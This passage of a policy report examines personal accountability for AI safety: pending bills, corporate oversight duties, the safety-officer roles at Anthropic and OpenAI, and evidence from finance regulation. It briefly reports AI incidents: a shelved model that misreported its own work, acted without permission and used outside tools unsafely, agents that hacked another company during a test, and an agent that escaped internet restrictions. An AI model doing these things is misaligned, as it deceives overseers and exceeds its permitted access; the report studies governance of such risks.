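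None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form very soon. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers under a Republican president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found bipartisan support for rules on frontier models, but warned that divided government made the scope and timing of any laws uncertain.

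### Proposals that put individuals at risk

Jayapal's charter plan has the strongest officer provisions of any proposal in Congress. It would bring back the oath that California dropped and require it every quarter instead of every year. At the recent pace of releases, each certificate would cover about one major model. The plan would also keep the chief safety officer separate from the executives who sign, so if the officer had objected in writing to the outdated intrusion test and the executives signed anyway, the objection would be strong evidence that they knew the test was outdated.

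The effect of the perjury threat depends largely on wording that hasn't been written yet. It would have some effect if executives had to swear that the company ran each required test on the version it released, but very little if they had to swear that the company "operated safely".

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced a plan on 3 September 2026 that WLRN describes as a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. The plan reportedly includes prison terms of up to 20 years for some decision-makers. They could be punished for deciding to develop or deploy it whether or not they had signed a certification, and a careful testing programme would presumably be no defence.

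The difficulty is telling executives exactly what the plan would forbid. A summary of the plan defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate humans. If a developer had a model that outperformed nearly every mathematician but couldn't reliably manage a small shop, reasonable people could disagree about whether the developer's next training run was a crime. US courts can strike down criminal laws that don't give people fair notice of what is forbidden, so the sponsors would need a measurable test. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because it identifies the model.

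The AI Kill Switch Act, a less drastic bill that WLRN also describes, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend them or shut them down. Such a duty on the company can leave open who decides when to do so. A company could probably comply by building a shutdown tool that only the chief executive may use, which would give the safety officer no more authority to order a stop than before.

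At the other end of the range, under Anthropic's proposed rules, being named as the responsible officer does not by itself expose a person to any penalty.

### When directors and officers fail to oversee

AI executives already face some personal liability under laws that don't mention AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have developed a duty of oversight for the people who run companies.

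Directors' duty of oversight began with *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company. Directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting legal and safety problems, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Ordinary carelessness does not make them liable, and for years these suits almost always failed.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholder suits against directors for failing to oversee safety can succeed when safety is central to the business. Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell, a Texas company, had killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for keeping itself informed about food safety. In 2021 a lower court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. The directors settled for $237.5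 million, which insurers paid on their behalf.

The duty also covers officers. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upwards. For a chief safety officer at an AI company, that area would include whether teams test the right models. An officer who discovered the outdated intrusion test and deliberately told nobody could be in breach, but one who failed to notice it would not be.

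These suits mainly protect shareholders. Any damages go to the company, and harm to the public matters only to the extent that it costs the company money. Because the claim belongs to the company, shareholders usually have to show that the board is too compromised to decide fairly whether to sue, which can take years.

But SB 53 may have made the duty more important. Delaware law forbids directors and officers from knowingly breaking the law, even when it is profitable. Before 2026, an AI company that ignored its own safety framework was mostly breaking a promise, but a large developer that does so now is breaking California law. An executive who knowingly orders it may therefore personally breach their duty of loyalty to the company under Delaware law. The damages will be small if the only result is a $1 million fine, but they could be enormous after a disaster that wiped out most of the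 company's value.

### Consumer protection and securities law

The FTC can act against individuals as well as companies for unfair or deceptive practices. If an AI company falsely told the public that it had tested a model, the agency could seek an order against an executive who took part in the deception or had the authority to control it. Courts have generally required an executive to pay money only if the executive also knew of the deception or was recklessly indifferent to it.

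An FTC order can also bind a person in their next job. A data breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, exposed the details of about 2.5 million people. The FTC's settlement, which became final in January 2023, bound Drizly's chief executive, James Cory Rellas, by name. If he later runs another company that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must make sure it has an information security programme. The order imposed no fine on him, but no employer or insurer can take over the duty for him. A comparable order for AI could require an executive who had lied about testing to set up independent checks at any developer they later joined.

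Securities law already requires the chief executives of listed frontier developers, such as Alphabet and Meta, to certify each quarterly and annual report under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The certificate covers the whole report, including any passage about AI safety. The certificate would be false if the report said that the company tests every frontier model before release, the chief executive knew that it did not, and the error was material.

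"Material" here means important to a reasonable investor, and what counts as important depends heavily on the company. One skipped test might barely matter to Alphabet's shareholders, because most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising. It is more likely to matter to shareholders of a company that only builds frontier models.

Going public would add a second, stricter signature requirement for a developer such as Anthropic. The chief executive, the finance chief and most of the directors must sign the registration statement, the document that describes the company to its first public investors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the signers and every director over a material misstatement in it without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. To avoid liability, a signer generally has to show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe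 the statement was true. This defense is close to the reasonable steps test, with the burden of proof on the officer.

An executive who signed a false sentence about safety testing could therefore owe money personally even if the mistake was honest, which is not true under any enacted frontier AI law. The Securities and Exchange Commission considers it against public policy for a company to indemnify its officers for this liability, though they can usually insure against it. The damages depend on how far the share price fell and go to investors, so anyone the untested model harmed would have to bring a separate claim.

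## Who answers for safety inside the frontier AI companies?

The frontier AI laws leave companies largely free to decide who answers for safety. Anthropic has given one person that job and published a list of that person's duties. OpenAI divides the job among several executives and committees, which it reorganised in the summer of 2026.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's designated safety officer is called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's voluntary safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", reviews major contracts, receives reports that the company has broken the policy, and decides how to interpret it. The officer must also ensure that the work gets enough resources. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer,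 in October 2024. The current policy doesn't name the officer.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. Staff experts draft the risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then approve it together and decide whether development or deployment can go ahead. In the Thursday case, the officer could presumably withhold approval until the team had repeated the intrusion test.

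This gives the officer the power to stop a release if both of them must agree to it. But the policy doesn't specify what happens when they disagree, or who can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can settle the disagreement or replace the officer, the officer can only advise.

The board usually learns of these decisions afterwards. The chief executive and the officer send each approved report to the directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose most of its directors. The board and the trust must approve a report themselves only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk. This extra check is sensible because the argument could justify almost any release if competitors were careless enough. The trust can also ask for an outside review of any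 report, and it must approve the reviewers.

The main weakness of the officer's role is that its duties conflict, because the same person carries out the policy, interprets it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Anthropic has reduced this problem in several ways. Staff can complain instead to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, which suggests that some executives do and that the post is senior. At least one director receives any complaint about the officer's own conduct, and the board gets a quarterly update on all complaints. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

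None of this addresses conflicts with another job the officer may hold. A chief science officer who is also the safety officer has to judge models from their own research programme. The CJEU's test for data protection officers, if applied to safety officers, would probably rule out that combination.

The officer's duties under Anthropic's policy cover only that policy, and the company addresses California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The same person may well be in charge of both, but the policy doesn't require it. A certification rule should therefore specify which document the officer is certifying.

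### OpenAI's executives and committees

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, to satisfy California and the EU. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. No individual is responsible for the whole. The published text summarizes what OpenAI gives the EU, so a fuller version may name the senior executive whom the code requires to monitor risk.

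OpenAI makes release decisions under an older document, its *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) stated that this committee can delay a release.

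If the Thursday case happened at OpenAI, the head of safety could object to the outdated test and the advisory group could agree, but the leadership could still release the model unless the committee stepped in. The outcome would depend largely on whether anyone told the committee before Thursday. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, but does not promise that all of them will be.

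The committee is a strength of the arrangement. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has evaluated frontier models for the US government, will join the committee. Unlike most corporate directors, both men would understand why a three-week-old intrusion test matters without having it explained to them.

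Below the board, safety posts have changed quickly. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026 as the company merged its safety and research organisations, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Saachi Jain took over, at first as interim head. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to the newsletter aidatumpoint in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*.

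Chen justified the merger by saying that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. This is the trade Thompson described, in which safety staff give up independence for information. Jain's teams will probably hear about a mismatched model version sooner, but their objection will go first to an executive who is also responsible for research. Under the EU's code, Glaese couldn't serve as the executive who monitors risk, because that person may not also be in charge of research.

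OpenAI also has, or had, a head of preparedness, whose job was to anticipate the most severe risks. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reports that Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 to fill the post, which OpenAI had advertised at $550,000 plus shares. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the risks of self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

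OpenAI denies disbanding the team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a spokesperson saying that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, so the disagreement is mostly about whether they still count as a team. For accountability, it matters more whether someone sees all the risks together, and according to OpenAI, Jain does.

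Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists further departures, including the head of ethics, who left after less than a year, and Joshua Achiam, who had led a team on the company's mission. Such turnover would complicate any yearly certificate. If OpenAI had to certify its compliance for 2026, Jain would be signing for a year in which Heidecke ran safety systems for about seven months. A law could require departing officers to sign for their own period before they leave.

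### The checklist applied to both companies

The table compares the two people closest to being designated safety officers against the eight features of an independent role. "Not stated" means that neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the point for that post.

| Feature | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI: head of safety systems |
|---|---|---|
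| The board appoints and removes the officer | Not stated | Not stated |
| Direct line to the board | Partly: sends decisions to the board together with the chief executive | Not stated; a board committee oversees release decisions |
| Pay not tied to launches or share price | Not stated | Not stated; the advertised pay for the head of preparedness included shares |
| Own budget and staff | Partly: oversees whether the policy gets enough resources | Leads the safety teams; control of the budget not stated |
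| Access to all information | Partly: sees risk reports, major contracts and complaints; test logs not stated | Not stated |
| Stop authority | Shared with the chief executive | Not stated; leadership can reject safety advice, and the board committee can delay a release |
| No conflicting duties | No: carries out the policy and hears complaints about it | Doubtful: reports to an executive who also runs research |
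| Channel to the regulator | Not stated, though staff agreements may not stop people raising safety concerns publicly | Not stated |

Anthropic's officer has more documented power, and OpenAI has a more specialised board committee. Neither company has published its rules on appointment, dismissal and pay. The Boeing and HBOS cases suggest asking about these rules first, because a chief executive can use them to bypass all the other safeguards.

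OpenAI has published more about what outside assessors can see than about what its own head of safety can see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, their staff can get saved versions of a model from different points in training, source code, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers. An assessor with that access could find out which version the intrusion team had tested. However, OpenAI gives this access by agreement, partly under political pressure, and none of the four has a documented power to stop anything.

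### How twelve safety frameworks scored

The most detailed comparison across the industry, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The paper gives supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

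The marks were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between combined best practice and the median company was widest for governance, where the scores were 75% and 20%. This is encouraging in one way, since companies can improve governance by copying each other, without waiting for a scientific advance.

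One criterion was whether the company had a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% because they mentioned a related role without describing it in detail. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues add that it is often unclear who makes the final decision on important steps such as pausing development, or who can veto them.

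These scores have several limits, most of which the study acknowledges. They measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI had a head of safety systems in 2025 and still scored zero, because its framework did not describe a risk officer. Companies also get credit for making a commitment regardless of its quality, and scoring involves judgment. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, also led the work that supplied the benchmark, so a company with a different but reasonable approach to risk could lose marks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published new frameworks since the study.

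The other large developers mostly gave the final decision to groups or senior management in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework listed several councils that could approve the response when a model reached a warning threshold, including its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Councils bring in more expertise than one officer has, but they make it harder to establish afterwards who approved a release. Meta left the decision to a leadership team. xAI planned to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers, which comes closer to naming an individual, although a risk owner without a budget or a veto would have little authority.

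Microsoft has a chief responsible AI officer, a post Natasha Crampton held in 2025. Its framework from that year left final approval of a risky model to the executive officers in charge of AI governance "or their delegates". If a law punishes whoever approved the release, a senior executive could use this delegation to pass both the decision and the liability to someone junior.

None of the twelve companies was Chinese. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed industry commitments. These included setting up organisational structures for the safety of frontier systems, but did not require a company to name anyone.

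### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

A safety officer's formal powers show what the officer could do, but it is easier to judge whether the officer's view counts from decisions in which the company gives something up. OpenAI made such a decision in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September, the day before its annual conference for software developers, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October.

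Jain explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview, reported in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks unaided, but less reliably honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press ahead without asking permission. It sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily.

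A head of safety would want to shelve the model after those tests, and Jain publicly defended doing so, but said only that "the company" had decided. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether Jain recommended shelving the model, whether the advisory group agreed, or whether any executive wanted to launch it anyway. So Jain's view seems to have prevailed, but perhaps nobody opposed it.

OpenAI's executives had their own reasons to be careful. Over the summer, hundreds of the company's internal agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had since joined Anthropic in calling for the industry to slow down. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and launching a model it knew to be less honest would have been embarrassing.

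A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose we initially think OpenAI's head of safety is equally likely to have real power or none. The chance of OpenAI shelving a model after tests like these might be 90% if the head of safety has real power and, given the summer's events, still 60% if not. Its decision to shelve the model should then raise our confidence that the post has real power from 50% to only 60%. In a quiet year, when executives unconstrained by a head of safety would have shelved the model just 20% of the time, the same decision should raise our confidence to about 82%.

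A better test would be a release that the head of safety opposed and the chief executive wanted. Outsiders can't identify such cases unless companies record what the safety officer recommended before each decision, who made the decision, and why that person overruled the officer if they did. NASA's system for disputed waivers produces a similar record.

### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment

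Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* was less absolute, saying that if the company could not implement the required safeguards immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 replaced the unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts.

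Anthropic argues that the danger to the public depends on all developers together. In its view, if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Under its current policy, the company will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In cases that its specific commitments don't cover, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

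Under Anthropic's current rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. If the company followed the same rule in February, the officer helped propose dropping the pause commitment rather than being overruled on it. The officer's private views are not public, and someone with doubts might still have joined the proposal.

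The change matters for anyone who might one day certify compliance. Under the old commitment, an officer who found that safeguards were missing could cite a written rule requiring the company to stop. Now the officer has to persuade the chief executive that the risks of going ahead outweigh the benefits. Certificates would also become harder to challenge. An investigator can check the statement "We had the required safeguards in place", but would find it almost impossible to disprove "We judged that the benefits justified the risks" without an email showing that the signer believed the opposite.

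The new policy gives outsiders more to read, including the risk reports and, in some cases, independent reviews of them. But it changes often, and Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. An officer signing a yearly certificate would have to check the company's conduct against whichever version applied at the time.

### Pauses in training

Stopping a training run is a harder test of a safety officer than delaying a launch, because few people outside the company would notice if the run continued. OpenAI has paused training at least twice since the Hugging Face incident. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), in August it halted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks. It was tightening its safeguards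 and rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* at the time.

In September it paused training on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Mint reports that a new monitoring system flagged the incident within 15 minutes. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models involved.

OpenAI announced both pauses as company decisions, without saying who ordered them or describing Jain's part. It is unclear who could order a pause over an executive's objection. The board committee's documented authority is to delay releases, but a model can do harm before it is released, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

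OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Someone would presumably have to approve that documentation, and a rule specifying who would largely settle who answers for safety.

Some of the answers may come out in court. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, the state could ask for the messages in which OpenAI's safety staff recommended stopping a model and the replies they received.

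## Did personal liability change behaviour in finance?

Finance has more evidence on personal liability than most industries, because banks and listed companies publish accounts and legislators have repeatedly changed the rules for the people who run them. The United States has made executives certify their companies' accounts, and Britain has made banks record which manager is responsible for what. American states have at various times changed how much of their own money bankers and company officers could lose.

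### Share prices and the first signatures

In June 2002, a month before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to certify their latest accounts under oath, or explain under oath why they couldn't. For 688 of them, the deadline was 14 August. If investors thought a signature made accounts more believable, a company's shares should have risen when its executives signed and fallen if they missed the deadline.

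Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied those 688 companies and found that neither happened. More than 95% of the companies certified on time, and the rest were already bankrupt or had well-publicised accounting problems. Haslem said in a Florida State University release (2007) that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad."

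This study's main weakness for this question is that share prices reflect what investors learned on the day, not what executives did beforehand. A finance chief might have spent July fixing the company's controls because they would soon have to swear to the accounts. If investors expected this, the share price would not move in August, even though the requirement to sign had worked as the SEC intended.

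Other studies of the same order did find a reaction. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports that shares in certifying companies rose, on average, by more than market movements would predict. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) examines 40 large US banking groups. On the days they certified, their shares beat expectations by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But the first two banks to certify, on 31 July, gained more than two points, and shares in the other banks rose that day too.

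Hirtle's explanation is that once two banks had signed, investors guessed that the rest would. Each bank's gains on 31 July and on its own signing day total about 0.85% to 1%, or $85 million to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion. The next 25 largest banks, which the order didn't cover, gained nothing on those dates, so a general rise in bank shares probably doesn't explain the gains.

However, the sample is small, and most of the banks made much of their gain on 31 July, before they had signed anything, so the total depends on Hirtle's explanation of that day. Also, 22 of the 37 banks in the final calculation filed a quarterly report on the day they certified, although Hirtle found similar gains at the other 15.

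The null result and the banking result could both be right. If 40 of 688 companies gained 0.9% and the others gained nothing, the average gain would be about 0.05%, which is too small to detect. Gains were larger at banks whose assets were harder for outsiders to judge, so a signature may be most valuable when outsiders have little information. That would be encouraging for AI, where outsiders can see very little of a developer's safety testing. But a gain limited to those 40 companies would not explain why *Swearing by the Numbers* found gains among certifying companies in general.

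### Did companies stop manipulating their profits?

A more direct test is whether companies reported their finances more honestly. A company that is $3 million short of its profit target can close the gap in two main ways. It can change an estimate in its books, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. Or it can change the business itself, by cancelling $3 million of research or offering discounts to bring next year's sales forward. The second method is usually legal and harder for an auditor to challenge, but it can cost shareholders more in the long run.

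In *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) looked for profit manipulation through accounting entries and through business decisions at 8,157 US companies outside finance between 1987 and 2005. They estimated what each company's accounting adjustments, production costs and spending would normally be, given its industry and the year, and treated unusual figures as signs of manipulation. Manipulation through accounting entries rose until 2001 and fell significantly after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, mostly because companies made fewer entries that inflated profits, while manipulation through business decisions rose after the act. They found the same switch at companies that had only just met a profit target, which had the most to gain from cheating.

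Cohen and colleagues' measure of accounting manipulation is rough. When they checked 12 companies with very large unusual adjustments, more than half turned out to have big write-offs or restructuring charges, which can be honest. More seriously, the act applied to almost every listed company at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without signatures. Cohen and colleagues accept that bad publicity and the prosecutions of executives after the scandals could have caused the fall in manipulation. Even if the act caused it, the study can't separate the effect of the signatures from that of the stricter audits and new regulator for auditors that the act also introduced.

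Later work has made the picture less clear. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of the original conclusions but had mixed success replicating the results, and found that the trends depended partly on research design choices. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* contradicts the idea that companies switched from accounting manipulation to manipulation through business decisions. In that study, both kinds fell at first. Accounting manipulation later returned to its old level, while the other kind stayed lower.

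*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) looked at signatures alone and found that companies whose executives voluntarily signed a certificate were less likely to inflate their profits. But honest executives are presumably more willing to volunteer, so the finding is weak evidence of what happens when the law makes everyone sign.

If companies did switch methods, AI regulators should expect a similar shift. An executive afraid to sign a false report on the intrusion test might stop tolerating false reports but ask for an easier test.

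### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley. He founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama, which had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. The company was also on the SEC's list in 2002, and Scrushy swore that its accounts were accurate.

In June 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, HealthSouth's former chief executive, on all 36 remaining counts, even though all five people who had served as the company's finance chief had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud and testified for the prosecution. The defence argued that they had run the fraud and hidden it from him. If five finance chiefs can't convince a jury that a chief executive knew the accounts were false, prosecutors would probably find it even harder to prove that an AI executive knew a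 safety test was inadequate.

Scrushy did not escape altogether. In 2009 an Alabama judge, in a civil suit by shareholders, found him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion. A civil court needs less certainty than a criminal jury, and judges may also be better than juries at following complicated accounts. (He also went to prison, but for bribery in an unrelated case.)

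The signature seems to have had more effect on Weston Smith, who was finance chief in the summer of 2002. Smith testified that he at first refused to sign the false accounts. He gave in, but went to prosecutors the following March. This is only one case, and Smith had already helped with the fraud, but it suggests that the second signature may matter more than the first, because each quarter a dishonest chief executive needs a finance chief who is also willing to risk prison.

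Prosecutors have brought few criminal cases over false certificates since then, and usually alongside ordinary fraud charges. The SEC has had more success with civil claims, which don't require proof beyond reasonable doubt. It has also used the repayment rule in section 304 against executives it did not accuse of wrongdoing. The first was Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, who agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million in bonuses and profits from share sales. An American executive whose company publishes false accounts is therefore more likely to lose money than to go to prison.

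### Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime

Britain took a different approach after the 2008 financial crisis. The parliamentary commission that reported on HBOS also examined the whole banking industry, and concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". It proposed deciding in advance who would be accountable for what.

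The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016 and covered insurers fully by the end of 2018. It is run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains the main parts.

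- **Approval:** a regulator must approve each senior manager before they start. This covers executives such as the finance chief, and some outside directors, such as the chair of the risk committee.
- **Statements of responsibilities:** each senior manager has a document listing what they are responsible for, and the firm keeps a map showing how all the statements fit together. Some duties, such as making sure that whistleblowing works, must appear on somebody's list.
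- **Certification:** the firm itself checks every year that less senior staff who could do serious damage are fit for their jobs.
- **References:** a firm that hires someone for one of these posts must ask their employers of the past six years about their conduct.

The "certification" in the regime's name means that a firm vouches for its staff. No senior manager has to certify that the firm has obeyed the law.

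The main threat to senior managers is the statutory duty of responsibility. To punish a manager under it, a regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the relevant part of the business, and that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The original law put the burden of proof on managers, but the government dropped that provision before it took effect, after the industry complained.

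Under a similar system for AI, one executive's statement would cover testing before release. After the Thursday release, the regulator would not need to prove that this executive knew about the old version. It would only need to show that the company had no sensible procedure for matching version numbers and that a competent executive would have set one up. The executive could not rely on ignorance as a defence, as Scrushy successfully did, at least for carelessness that breaks a rule.

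### How far can we trust a regulator's survey?

For its evaluation of the regime, the PRA surveyed 140 firms, and 120 responded. Among senior managers who responded, 94% thought the regime had brought meaningful improvement in the industry, as did 96% of the staff who administered it. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, an article for a professional body in finance, points out that the respondents were less than 10% of about 1,500 regulated firms. The small share isn't the main problem, since a result like 96% from a random sample of 120 firms would normally be within about four points of the truth. The 20 firms that did not reply aren't a serious problem either, because even if all of them disliked the regime, about 81% of the 140 would still have approved of it.

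The bigger problem is that the Prudential Regulation Authority was surveying firms it regulates, and it advised "a degree of caution" about the results for that reason. A bank has little to gain by telling its regulator that a major reform was pointless, and the senior managers who answered were judging whether people like themselves had improved. The survey also had no comparison group, because all British banks joined the regime on the same day.

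Firms' answers to the PRA's survey were not all meant to please the regulator. Half said the regime had made the industry more averse to risk, which the PRA was unlikely to welcome. Answers about specific procedures are also more believable than answers about behaviour in general. While 94% of firms reported better handovers between managers and 79% reported clearer board responsibilities, only 47% reported better whistleblowing procedures. Firms that only wanted to please the PRA would probably have rated everything highly.

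An outside survey gives modest support to the view that the regime changed behaviour. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asks bank staff each year whether their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is probably the best evidence discussed here, because staff have less reason than managers to rate managers too favourably. But the regime may not explain the whole rise, since the group of staff surveyed changed over those years and memories of the financial crisis were fading.

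The PRA's records are less encouraging than the surveys. Firms must tell the PRA whenever they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years it received 16 reports about senior managers, who held roughly 7,850 posts. That is about one report a year for every 2,200 posts. The PRA itself thought the number looked low. Either senior managers behaved extremely well or firms were reluctant to report them. Firms did cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA couldn't tell whether the regime had led to more cuts than its older pay rules already required.

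UK Finance, a trade association, found in its *SMCR* survey that senior managers clearly understood how regulators could hold them accountable. Some respondents complained that the regime had led firms to concentrate on recording decisions instead of looking at their culture as a whole. Written records could still help an investigator find out who approved a release, but keeping good records does not ensure that managers make good decisions.

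### Few penalties, and a lighter regime

Between January 2016 and late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, mostly over conduct that predated the new rules. Few investigations by either regulator have led to a published penalty under those rules.

Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague he had hired. In 2018 the regulators fined him £642,430 and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000, but he kept his job. The FCA later found that he had recklessly approved a letter to it containing misleading statements about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In June 2025 a tribunal, sitting without a jury, upheld a ban on his holding senior posts in the industry and a fine of about £1.1 million. An AI law might treat a false safety certificate similarly.

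Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018 and left many of them unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its main supplier properly, and that he had relied too easily on the supplier's assurances that it was ready.

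An AI executive who relied on a team leader's sub-certification without asking about model versions would have made a similar mistake. But the fine was far smaller than the £48.65 million TSB paid, and it came five years after the failure. British rules at least forbid a firm from paying an employee's regulatory fine.

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) aims to reduce the burden on firms without lowering standards, and ministers have spoken of halving that burden. The Treasury proposed removing the annual certification of less senior staff from statute, so that regulators could replace it with something more flexible, and letting firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval. The regulators had already begun to approve applications faster. Most of these changes concern paperwork, and the proposals largely preserve the principle that a named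 manager answers for each part of the business. This suggests that even a government looking for things to cut thinks the principle is worth keeping.

### Bankers whose wives' money was at stake

The best evidence that personal liability changes conduct comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), a study of New England banks between 1867 and 1880. If a national bank failed, its shareholders, who included its managers, could lose their shares and could also have to pay its creditors up to the face value of those shares.

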